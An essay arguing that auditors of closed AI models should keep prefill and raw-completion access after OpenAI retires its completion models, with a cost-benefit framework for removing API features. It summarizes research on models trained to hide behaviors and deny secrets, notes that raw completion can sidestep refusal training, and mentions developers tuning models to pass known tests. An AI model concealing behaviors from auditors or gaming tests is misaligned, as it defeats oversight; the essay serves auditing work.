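Few businesses still need raw completion, and OpenAI scheduled its remaining completion models to shut down in the autumn of 2026. People who score text, write fiction or study how models learn can mostly switch to open-weight models, but auditors of closed models can't, because testing one model doesn't reveal what is hidden in another. These auditors should keep access to features such as prefill and raw completion when the public loses it, at least where the provider's own auditors keep it. The evidence suggests that this access would help a lot with some models and very little with others, but a provider can offer it at fairly low risk.

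### What chat can't do

Raw completion lets a researcher measure how much probability a model assigns to a text that somebody else wrote. To test a model for stereotypes, for example, a researcher might supply two sentences that differ only in whether a nurse is "he" or "she", and compare their logprobs. If the texts differ in length, the longer one usually has a lower total, because nearly every extra token adds a negative number. Researchers therefore often use the average:

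$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. In a chat, the model replies to the two sentences instead of scoring them, though it can name the more likely one. OpenAI's 2023 restriction on "echo" had already made this kind of scoring harder.

Raw completion also continues text more naturally than an assistant does. A novelist can give a base model the first half of a chapter and get the next paragraph in the same style, while an assistant may add an introduction, tidy up the prose or end with a request for feedback. In 2023, OpenAI listed a version of this problem, the "chattiness" of replies, among the gaps it still had to close in its chat interface.

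Base models are also awkward to use because they keep generating text. A developer explains in *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that these models were never trained to end an answer. Developers have to set a maximum length and a stop sequence, a piece of text that makes the API cut off the output.

Researchers who want to know where an assistant's behavior comes from need to compare the assistant with its base model, which is the same model before assistant training. Suppose an assistant flatters its users. If the base model also writes flattering replies when it continues a conversation, the habit probably came from the text the base model was trained on. If it doesn't, assistant training probably introduced the habit.

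Refusal training offers less protection in raw completion because models learn to refuse within conversations. Base models have had no such training. Assistant models have, but plain text without chat markers doesn't look like those conversations, so the model may continue it like any other document. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) included raw completion in its tests of auditing methods for a similar reason, since it may bring out information that a model hides when it answers as an assistant.

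The base models OpenAI was still selling in 2026 posed little danger, though. They dated from 2023, were weak by current standards and didn't reliably follow instructions. A base version of a current top model would be much riskier, because it would have most of the assistant version's knowledge without the training to refuse harmful requests.

### OpenAI's retreat from raw completion

OpenAI's first interface for its language models, launched in June 2020, offered only raw completion. The company added a chat interface in March 2023 and has been retiring the older one since.

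| Announced | What OpenAI decided to end | Planned end date |
|---|---|---|
| March 20, 2023 | Codex models, including code-davinci-002 | March 23, 2023 |
| July 6, 2023 | The original GPT-3 base models | January 4, 2024 |
| August 29, 2024 | New fine-tuning of babbage-002 and davinci-002 | October 28, 2024 |
| September 26, 2025 | babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 28, 2026 |
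| April 22, 2026 | Completion versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | October 23, 2026 |

The Codex shutdown went badly. OpenAI had trained the Codex models to write code and offered them free in a limited beta, then gave users three days' notice of the shutdown. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, pointed out that people used the main model for many other purposes. Willison thought the short notice was shaking their confidence in OpenAI as a platform.

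Researchers complained because they could not properly repeat experiments on Codex once it no longer ran. If a newer model gave a different result, the original finding might have been wrong, or the models might differ. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. Some of these may not have depended on the model, but the count also missed papers published elsewhere or still in draft.

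OpenAI partly reversed its decision within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing, "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model", and promising to keep supporting it for researchers. OpenAI was still supporting the model ten weeks after the announced shutdown. Its *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records engineers restoring the model after a brief failure on June 2.

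It didn't last long, however. In July, OpenAI scheduled code-davinci-002 for final shutdown on January 4, 2024. It classed the model as a base model but recommended replacing it with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model it had trained to follow instructions. OpenAI therefore had no alternative for researchers who wanted a base model of similar ability. Microsoft's cloud customers who had already set up the model could use it until June 14, 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

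That July, OpenAI labeled the completion interface "legacy" in *GPT-4 API general availability* and said it had no plans to release new models on that interface. It said that chat often gave better results and that retiring old models would free up computing capacity. It mentioned one security benefit: chat keeps instructions separate from users' text, which makes it harder for that text to override them. This protects developers from their users and has little to do with people using raw completion to get harmful output.

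OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists reliability, an easier choice of models and declining use as the reasons for retiring the models that OpenAI decided to retire in September 2025. The decline was real, but OpenAI partly caused it. Chat already accounted for 97% of the use of its GPT models in July 2023, and after that, anyone who wanted a newer model had to use chat. A low number of users in 2025 therefore shows that most people preferred better models to raw completion, but not how many would have used raw completion on a good model.

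OpenAI gave a year's notice in September 2025, which was much better than three days. But the replacements it recommended, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, are both assistants. It later scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini for shutdown too, on December 11, 2026, less than eleven weeks after the shutdown of the models it was supposed to replace. Developers can ask OpenAI's sales team about paying for dedicated capacity, which in some cases keeps a retired model running. This may suit a large company but is unlikely to help a graduate student who wants to repeat an experiment.

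### What do these features add to an audit?

Anthropic removed public access to partial prefill on Claude Opus 4.6 but kept it for its automated auditor, a language model that looks for behavior Anthropic didn't intend or doesn't know about. It did so because prefill could add "modest additional value" in getting Claude to describe itself. The auditor can also have the underlying model write in roles other than the assistant's, such as the user's.

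Anthropic publicly released Petri, a modified version of its audit system. But people who run Petri on Opus 4.6 through the public API can't use partial prefill, so they have weaker tools than Anthropic does. Anthropic's word "modest" suggests the loss is small, and the company had told its own auditor to rely less on partial prefill than before.

Sheshadri and colleagues offer a better measure of how useful such features are. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. A language model acting as an investigator then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The researchers repeated the investigation 16 times for each model and set of tools, counting each attempt as a success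 if any guess was right.

In some setups, the investigator wrote its own prompts for a tool. In others, a helper model wrote many varied prompts at once and returned all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success without the helper | Success with the helper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | Not reported |
| Prefill | About 35% | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn | About 35% | 53.2% |
| Raw completion | About 35% | 58.0% |

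The features made no difference by themselves, but with the helper they produced the three best results of the setups tested. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the features are valuable if the investigator has support in using them. That is plausible, though some of the improvement may have come from the helper's many prompts. Separating the two effects would require giving an investigator the same helper with ordinary chat only, which doesn't appear to be among the 13 setups compared.

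The gains also depended heavily on how the models had learned their hidden behaviors. With raw completion and the helper, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on invented documents that described the behavior. This may be because a model trained on thousands of reports about itself reproduces them when it continues plain text. The gains were much smaller on models trained on conversations that demonstrated the behavior, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

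Prefill did better in an earlier and simpler test. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Prefill-based techniques let an auditor discover the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings, though guessing would have been right half the time in the gender test. The techniques worked much worse in the third setting, where training had strongly suppressed one particular word. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer ordinary conversation might also have uncovered the secrets.

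Losing these features would therefore weaken some audits considerably and barely affect others. Auditors can't know in advance which kind of model they are dealing with, which is a good reason to have the tools available.

### The case for gated access

Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that developers should keep powerful models on their own servers and control what each kind of user can do with them. Approved researchers could get deeper access than the public if they agreed not to share information that would help someone rebuild the model. Or a researcher could send the developer a program that analyzes the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. A developer who grants access in these ways can later withdraw it, which isn't possible once a model's parameters are published.

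*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need some form of special access because ordinary access hides too much. Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and seeing its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's parameters and internal calculations, and fine-tune it. Grey-box access falls in between and can include logprobs.

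Casper and colleagues note that black-box tests can find failures but can't prove there are none, because nobody can try every input. The results also depend on which prompts the auditors think of. Fine-tuning can reveal a dangerous ability that refusals were hiding. They warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public or a regulator unwarranted trust in a model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access. It treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that the results reflect the system's actual behavior and that the risks are lower than with deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum for an informative audit can still be too little for a thorough one.

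The results from *AuditBench* weaken part of the case for white-box access. Tools that read or altered a model's internal calculations did worse overall than the best black-box tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't let the investigator fine-tune the models or use their internals to search for inputs that make them fail. Casper and colleagues list both among the main benefits of white-box access.

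Prefill and raw completion are black-box tools, because the auditor only submits text and reads the output. When a provider removes them for everyone, auditors lose part of the access that Casper and colleagues already considered too limited. Restoring these features to auditors would reveal much less about the model than white-box access would. If the provider still uses them internally, it has also already done most of the engineering.

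### Objections to giving researchers more

#### Slow approval

AI Snake Oil criticized OpenAI's Codex researcher program for not explaining who counted as a researcher, how long applicants would wait for an answer or how long their access would last. Slow approval is even more damaging before a model's release, when evaluators may have only a few days to test it. Providers could avoid much of this delay by approving organizations in advance instead of making them apply again for every model.

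#### Favoritism

A provider that has to judge hundreds of applications will be tempted to choose famous universities and people it already knows. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends standard procedures across companies to keep special access from entrenching inequalities among researchers. It suggests that in the United States the NAIRR, a national program that provides resources for AI research, could set these procedures. Published criteria would mainly help researchers at lesser-known institutions, who have no contact at the company to ask.

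#### Loss of independence

Researchers who need a company's permission to study its model may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company. They could also lose their accounts because tests for harmful behavior look like misuse. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that governments create an access program run by an independent mediator. It also recommends that companies protect good-faith research through safe harbor policies and decide researchers' appeals quickly.

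Shevlane likewise suggests that governments or independent organizations could set the rules for access. He doubts that publishing models openly would spread power more fairly, because it lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. His argument is a reasonable answer to people who want every model released, but it doesn't help a researcher who has just lost access after criticizing the company, whereas an independent mediator would.

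#### Leaked credentials

Someone could steal a researcher's login, or a dishonest researcher could misuse their access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) recommend precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's task requires, and logs of all activity. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to competitors, since AI companies regularly hire from one another.

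The harm a stolen login can do depends on the feature. Someone who stole a login with prefill access to Opus 4.6 would get a technique that the public could use on earlier Claude models, and Anthropic could cancel the login as soon as it noticed the theft. A version of the model without refusal training would be far more dangerous in the wrong hands, so a provider should vet people more strictly before giving them access.

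These precautions can conflict with auditors' independence. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US agency NTIA, supports monitoring researchers who use sensitive parts of an AI system. But a company that records everything auditors do also learns which tests they run. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer with this knowledge can change how the model behaves on the tests without fixing the underlying problem. An outside organization could hold the records and release them only if it suspected misuse, though this might slow the response to a stolen login.

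### How access works in 2026

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators mostly get black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and have days rather than weeks to use it. Apollo Research, an independent safety organization, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, though other evaluations have lasted more than 20 working days.

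The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
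| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

These levels would make it easier to compare audits, but they don't determine who gets prefill. A company could truthfully say it gave an evaluator black-box access whether or not the evaluator could write the start of the model's reply. Contracts and audit reports should therefore list the available features as well as the access level.

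The arrangements still vary from company to company. RUSI, a British security think tank, held a meeting of about 40 experts. Its account of the meeting, *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, describes the arrangements as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies, with no shared definition of access. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends time limits on access, a system for reporting incidents, and a chart that matches each kind of access to its risks.

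Researchers outside formal evaluations have even less information. Anthropic invited them to apply for continued access to Opus 4.1 after it retired the model, but it is hard to find figures on how many people apply to such programs, how many are accepted and how long they wait. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether gated access works or mostly serves a few well-connected groups. Providers could publish them without revealing anything about their models.

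### Are open-weight models good enough?

For most people who used raw completion, open-weight models are an adequate substitute and in some ways an improvement. The novelist can download a base model and have it continue a chapter. A researcher can score any text, compare a base model with the assistant made from it if the developer released both, and keep the exact copy used in an experiment. No company can withdraw that copy on three days' notice, which is why AI Snake Oil recommended open models after the Codex shutdown.

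OpenAI's retired base models were weak enough that many free models can replace them. Someone who used the cheapest one for an occasional experiment may find it too much work to run an open-weight model themselves, but raw completion on a hosted open-weight model would solve most of that problem.

Auditors can use open-weight models to develop their methods, as both Sheshadri and Cywiński did, but not to find out whether Claude or GPT-6 has a hidden behavior. Even among versions of the same Llama model, the benefit of raw completion ranged from very large to almost nothing, depending on how the researchers had trained them. A good result on an open model is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would work on a closed one, and an auditor can find out only by trying it there.

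## What should decide whether a feature is removed, restricted or kept?

A provider should remove a feature only if removal prevents more harm than it causes honest users, and only if no milder measure would work nearly as well. Providers can rarely measure either harm precisely, but rough estimates often show which option is best. These estimates are least useful when the harm from misuse is rare and catastrophic, and a provider that stands to gain from a removal can easily distort them.

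### How much harm passes through the feature?

A successful attack in a laboratory shows that misuse is possible. A provider also needs to know how often real customers misuse the feature and how badly that misuse hurts other people. It should not combine a thousand hateful posts and one usable set of instructions for a weapon into a single total, because the harms differ so much in severity.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step analysis for open-weight models that works just as well for API features. The analyst names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and how, then describes the existing risk and defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defenses could deal with it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies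 of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

The examples in "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (February 2024) show why a provider should assess each kind of misuse separately. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that open models added little to the danger of criminals finding software flaws automatically, because criminals already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. But it concluded that open models added a lot to the danger of fake sexual images of real people, because they made the images much easier to produce and good defenses were lacking. The conclusion about software flaws would need to be reassessed for today's much more capable models.

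If the harm turns out to be slight, the provider can stop there and keep the feature.

### How much would continue elsewhere?

Removing a feature eliminates only its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with a baseline of the same world without the feature.

Determined attackers who lose access to a feature will not necessarily go elsewhere. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions that would have to hold for misuse simply to move to a competitor's model: attackers must know about the alternative, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

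The same conditions apply to features. Someone who can't prefill a new Claude model could download an open-weight model instead, but they may not know which one would help, may lack the hardware to run a large one, and may get worse answers. They may also have been using both models already, using the open model for whatever Claude refused.

A provider can estimate how much misuse would move elsewhere by asking a test team to attempt the same harmful tasks with the feature, without it, and with the best free alternative. After a change, it can check whether accounts it had caught misusing the feature turn to other methods. Neither approach counts people who leave for another company, so the estimate will usually be a range.

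### What would honest users lose?

West (2020), in slides on removing features from the Chrome browser, said the main things to find out are why the feature is bad for the web, whether users will notice its removal, how widely developers rely on it, and whether alternatives exist. Chrome's engineers have answered these questions for years, and AI providers can borrow several of their methods.

Browser developers start with how widely a feature is used. Chromium's *Blink principles of web compatibility* (2017), from the open-source project behind Chrome, treats a change that affects 0.1% of page views as large and one that affects 0.001% as small but not trivial. Chrome users view around 771 billion pages a month, so breaking even 0.0001% of them would frustrate someone about every three seconds.

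Usage alone is a poor guide, though. After several removals had annoyed web developers, Vafai (2014), in *rethinking our removal policy*, told Chromium's developers that the share of page views shouldn't be their only measure. Chromium later removed a feature that opened a dialog box and paused the page until the user responded. Fewer than 0.006% of page views used it, but Chromium reports that removing it caused a lot of pain, particularly inside companies, because there was no good workaround and company systems seldom appeared in the statistics.

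An AI provider has better usage data than a browser maker, since every request passes through its servers. But a count of prefilled requests would not distinguish between developers who start the reply with a brace, those resuming a long translation, and those whose software adds an assistant message by accident. To address this kind of problem, Chromium's engineers sometimes examine a random sample of affected sites and sort them by how badly the change would break each one. A provider could do the same with requests, if its privacy terms allow it, or survey a sample of customers.

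The loss also depends on what replaces the feature. Chromium considers it high risk to remove even a minor capability that developers can't get any other way. When its engineers wanted to retire WebSQL, a database built into the browser, one partner convinced them that its application would become too slow. They went ahead only after introducing a faster way to store files and showing that a database ran well on top of it. An AI provider should also test a replacement on the hardest real use it can find, since almost any replacement will work for the easy ones.

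### Would a milder measure do nearly as well?

Many measures fall between monitoring a feature and removing it, so providers should compare removal with each realistic alternative, not only with doing nothing. They should ask the same questions about each option.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view about releasing model weights. They write that the choice is often which release channel suits a model, and that staged release or access for vetted researchers preserves many of the benefits of openness. They recommend the most intensive testing for models more capable than the best closed ones, and only light measures for models well below them. An API provider can likewise offer fine-tuning on an old model and withhold it on its newest one.

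### A simple formula

The answers fit into one formula for the yearly net benefit of a change:

$$\text{net benefit} = H(1-r) - V(1-q) - T$$

Here $H$ is the yearly harm done through the feature, and $r$ is the share of that harm that would continue by other routes. $V$ is the yearly value honest users get from the feature, and $q$ is the share of that value a replacement preserves. $T$ is the cost of rewriting programs, spread over several years. Keeping the feature unchanged scores zero, so a change is worth making if its score is positive and no other option scores higher.

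The numbers in the example below are invented. The feature causes 10 units of harm a year and gives honest users 20 units of value. For the restriction, $r$ also includes misuse that gets past the new limits.

| Option | $r$ | Harm prevented | $q$ | Value lost | $T$ | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, with 30% displaced | 0.3 | 7 | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| Remove, with 60% displaced | 0.6 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
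| Restrict | 0.4 | 6 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | +4.5 |

Removal is worthwhile in the first row and harmful in the second, though only the displaced share differs. The break-even point is a displaced share of 40%. A provider that can't measure displacement can still calculate this point and judge whether the true share is likely to be above or below it, which is easier than estimating the share itself.

In the first row, the restriction prevents slightly less harm than removal, but honest users lose 1.5 units instead of 6. The restriction also has a larger margin for error, since it would still score +1.5 if 70% of the harm continued. With these figures, removal scores higher than the restriction only when the feature does more than 45 units of harm a year, because only then does the extra tenth of the harm it prevents exceed the extra 4.5 units that honest users lose.

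Browser engineers reason similarly. WebKit, which develops the engine behind Apple's Safari, weighs the net downsides of removing a feature against those of keeping it, and tries to rely on data rather than opinion wherever it can.

The formula treats $r$ and $q$ as separate, but they are often linked. If a competitor still offers the feature, both attackers and honest developers can switch to that competitor. Switching is probably easier for attackers, because someone who wants one harmful answer can get it from any model that will give it, while a company has to move a whole product and test it again. A provider that points to the alternatives available to its customers should therefore admit that attackers can use them too.

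### Rare catastrophes

For frequent, moderate harm such as spam, a provider can estimate $H$ from experience. For a disaster that has never happened, $H$ is a guess at the probability multiplied by a guess at the damage. Suppose misuse of a feature could cause a disaster that does 100,000 units of damage, and nobody knows the yearly probability to within a factor of a hundred. The other invented figures in the table are unchanged, with 30% of the harm continuing after removal and 40% after the restriction.

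| Yearly chance of disaster | $H$ | Remove | Restrict | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | −5.3 | −0.9 | Keep |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | +1 | +4.5 | Restrict |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | +64 | +58.5 | Remove |

Experts could reasonably hold any of these three estimates, so the formula can't give a single answer. A provider can, however, lean toward caution by a stated amount. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) suggests leaving a margin of safety, a buffer between the estimated risk and the real one, and making it larger when the harm is more severe or less certain. A provider whose best guess is 1 in 10,000 might decide as if the chance were 1 in 1,000.

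A provider can also measure part of a removal's effect on misuse instead of guessing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a method in which a test team measures how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. The developer then uses the result to estimate how many real attackers that effort would deter. A provider could include the removal of a feature in this calculation as the extra days of work an attacker would need.

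Caution of this kind needs a limit, because someone can imagine a disaster involving almost any feature. The provider should be able to describe, step by step, how the feature would contribute to one. This is possible for fine-tuning a top model on biology, but difficult for a setting that reveals the width of the model's last layer.

### When every provider points to the others

The displaced share depends on what other companies do, so companies may each keep a feature that they would do better to remove together. Suppose two providers offer the same feature, each with the invented figures above. If one removes it, 60% of the misuse continues, mostly at the other, and the net benefit is −2, so neither acts. But if both removed it and only 20% of the misuse continued elsewhere, they would prevent 16 units of harm and lose 12 units of benefit, for a net benefit of +4.

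Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six AI companies' safety policies already referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. The policy sensibly required OpenAI to confirm the facts, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Williams and colleagues still worry that the least responsible company could end up setting the standard, and they note that an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

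The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in risk each look acceptable but together become dangerous. It recommends setting a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring how much risk each release adds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could grow exponentially if developers keep comparing new models only with existing ones.

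*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies don't consistently specify whether they compare a model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The Frontier Model Forum sees a case for each approach. A fixed pre-AI baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on.

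Providers could report both how much a feature adds to what people can do with this year's open-weight models and how much it adds to what they could do in 2023. Prefill, for example, may add little by the first measure and a great deal by the second. If the first figure keeps shrinking while the second grows, the industry as a whole has become more dangerous, even if no single decision looks bad.

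Pointing to competitors is a weak excuse when the potential harm is catastrophic. The LessWrong essay *marginal risk is bs* notes that there are only about three to ten leading AI developers. Each is therefore responsible for about a third to a tenth of the total risk, which is still too much when the risk is human extinction.

### Small groups with no substitute

A loss of 4 units could mean that every user loses a fifth of the feature's value, or that most users lose nothing and a few lose everything. The formula treats these cases as equal, but users who lose everything may have to close a product or abandon a research project.

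Chrome's engineers once removed an obscure way of loading stored files inside a web page. It appeared in 0.0000008% of page views, less than a tenth of the level they generally consider trivial, so they skipped the deprecation period. But the removal severely disrupted customers who ran Chrome on kiosks, the public terminals found in places like shops, and the engineers had to restore the feature for Chrome's own type of app.

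A provider should therefore list the groups that have no substitute and look for an exception for each. Gated access for auditors who need prefill takes little effort and preserves most of the benefit of closing the feature to the public, but vetting a hobbyist who resumes broken-off translations may not be worth the time. The provider may still remove the feature, but it should tell these people plainly that they will lose out, rather than claim that structured outputs have replaced it.

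### A provider's own losses

When a competitor copies a model, the provider loses sales. If the provider counts those losses as harm, it can justify removing almost any feature. Suppose 7 of the 10 units of harm in the example are the provider's lost sales and the other 3 fall on the public. If we count only public harm, removal with 30% displacement scores −3.9 instead of +1, and the restriction's score falls from +4.5 to +0.3.

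Lost sales are a real harm, and a company that can't recover its costs may invest less in research or safety. But part of what the provider loses goes to the competitor's customers, who get a cheaper product. A provider should report harm to other people's safety separately from harm to its own revenue, so developers can see how much they are giving up to prevent each.

The same bias can affect $V$. A provider sees what customers pay for a feature, but customers often gain more than they pay. The provider may also point to low use after it has stopped offering the feature on its best models, as OpenAI did with raw completion.

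Chromium has a rule against giving special treatment to the websites of Google, its main sponsor. The project once made a change that it expected to affect mobile Gmail, even though the Gmail team had not yet agreed to update it. The rule covers web page features but not the extension interface that ad blockers relied on, where Google's commercial interest was much larger.

### Three published procedures

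None of the published procedures covers all of these questions, but each is strong on some of them.

| | Chrome's removal process | Marginal-risk analysis | U.S. misuse guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Accepts more disruption for better security | Assesses each threat separately | Estimates likelihood and impact for each threat |
| Displacement | Not covered | The central question | Considers tools attackers already have |
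| Users' losses | Covers use, severity and replacements in detail | Not weighed | Mentions costs and benefits briefly |
| Who decides | Three approvers, after public discussion | Whoever does the analysis | The company, by its own risk tolerance |

Chrome's process is best at protecting users. According to Chrome for Developers' *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome*, an engineer who wants to remove a web feature posts an "Intent to Deprecate" and then an "Intent to Remove" on a public mailing list, often combined in one message. Three of the people responsible for Chrome's web interfaces must approve any significant change. The review is real but not very strict. Between April 2013 and March 2017, reviewers considered over 200 proposals and eventually approved some version of about 85%.

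AI providers shouldn't copy every part of Chrome's approach. Chrome doesn't usually remove a feature that other browsers plan to keep, because websites need to work in all of them. A provider that followed this rule would have to keep prefill for as long as DeepSeek did, however much harm it caused. Chrome's engineers also mostly deal with mistakes and outdated technology, so they rarely have to consider where attackers will go next.

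Marginal-risk analysis deals with attackers but doesn't determine whether to remove, restrict or keep a feature. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of. The value and migration terms in the formula add the benefits to the comparison.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance comes closest to advice about API features. Its examples include limiting high-risk features to lower-risk users and considering when to allow fine-tuning through an API. It defines misuse as deliberate harm to public safety or national security, which excludes a provider's lost sales. But the guidance is voluntary, and it recommends that companies consider costs and benefits without explaining how to measure what developers lose. The January 2025 version was a draft, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing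 Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on it until that March.

A provider could combine the three by using marginal-risk analysis to estimate the harm, Chrome's methods to estimate the loss, and the institute's margin of safety for severe dangers. Chrome's public discussion may be the hardest part to adopt, since attackers would read it too.

### What should a provider publish?

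A provider should publish its evidence for each part of the formula, because developers can't check a decision from a one-sentence explanation that cites security or declining use.

| Estimate | Evidence to publish |
|---|---|
| Harm | Confirmed misuse by type and severity, with the provider's own losses listed separately |
| Displacement | Results of test attacks with the feature, without it and on freely available models |
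| Value to users | How many customers use the feature, for what, and which groups have no substitute |
| Replacement | Error rates and costs on common tasks, and the uses it doesn't cover |
| Migration | The experience of customers who tried the change early |

A provider that cites figures on misuse should give comparable figures for honest use, which Google didn't do when it cited 42% for malicious extensions. The provider should also name the milder measures it considered and explain why it rejected them. Otherwise readers can't tell whether removal was the best option or just the easiest to build.

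Usage figures should be the easiest to release. Chrome publishes anonymous counts of how often web pages use each feature, according to Chromium's *Web compat analysis tools*. AI providers may not want competitors to see exact numbers, but they could publish percentages.

Publishing some evidence would help attackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends sharing as much about safeguards as a company can without making them ineffective. A provider can report how often an attack succeeded without explaining how it worked, and let an outside evaluator check the details. It should also state in advance what would make it reconsider its decision, such as a new model that resists the attack or evidence that most misuse has moved elsewhere.

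### When can a provider act first?

A provider usually has time to collect this evidence before deciding, because it can still disable an API feature within hours if the danger grows.

The risk of waiting depends on how much harm the feature does. In the invented example, a three-month investigation would allow at most 1.75 units of preventable harm. If the provider closed the feature at once and the evidence later showed that this was wrong, honest users would have lost 1 unit of value in those months, plus up to 6 units of rewriting if $T$ stands for work spread over three years. Waiting therefore risks the smaller loss. If the feature did 100 units of harm a year, the same delay would allow 17.5 units of preventable harm, and it would make sense to act before investigating.

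Chromium makes a similar exception for emergencies, saying that stopping serious active exploitation of a browser flaw may outweigh most other factors. A provider doesn't always need to wait for victims. A laboratory attack was reason enough to disable SharedArrayBuffer, because few websites yet depended on it.

Distillation is a harder case, because a competitor can collect more outputs during every week of notice. But this mostly harms the provider, which can meanwhile ban suspicious accounts or apply the change to new customers first, as Anthropic did with edited conversations. A provider should need stronger grounds to break its customers' programs overnight to protect itself than to protect others.

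An emergency closure should be temporary at first, with a date by which the provider will either publish its evidence or restore the feature. Without a deadline, the provider has little reason to finish its investigation, because the developers who needed the feature most will soon have rewritten their programs or left.

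## How should a provider carry out a removal?

A provider should find out who depends on the feature, offer a working replacement, and remove the feature on a date announced well in advance. Before that date, it should switch the feature off for a few hours at a time, because many developers miss announcements but notice when their programs fail. If people are using the feature to do serious harm, the provider has to remove it first and take most of the other steps afterward. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise some notice before they retire a model, but only Google's cloud terms clearly promise it for features too.

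### How GitHub ended passwords for Git

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, removed a feature in a way that other companies can learn from. For years, the feature had let programmers log in with their ordinary GitHub password when they sent code using Git, a tool that records every version of a project. People reuse passwords, so a thief who got one from another website could try it on GitHub.

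GitHub wanted customers to use access tokens instead. These are long random codes, unrelated to the tokens a language model reads. A customer can create one for each device, limit what that token can do, and cancel it without affecting the others.

In July 2020, GitHub warned customers that Git passwords would stop working at some point after mid-2021 (*Token authentication requirements for API and Git operations*, 2020). That December, it set the exact date (*Token authentication requirements for Git operations*, 2020).

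| Date | What GitHub did |
|---|---|
| July 30, 2020 | Gave the first warning about Git passwords |
| September 30 and October 28, 2020 | Refused passwords on its API for two three-hour periods each day |
| November 13, 2020 | Ended passwords on its API |
| December 15, 2020 | Set the date for Git and promised to email people still using passwords |
| June 30 and July 28, 2021 | Temporarily refused passwords for Git |
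| August 12, 2021 | Posted a final reminder |
| August 13, 2021 | Ended passwords for Git |

GitHub's final reminder, *Git password authentication is shutting down* (2021), included the hour of the shutdown. The Register's *GitHub picks Friday 13th to kill off password-based Git authentication* (2021) gives it as 16:00 UTC.

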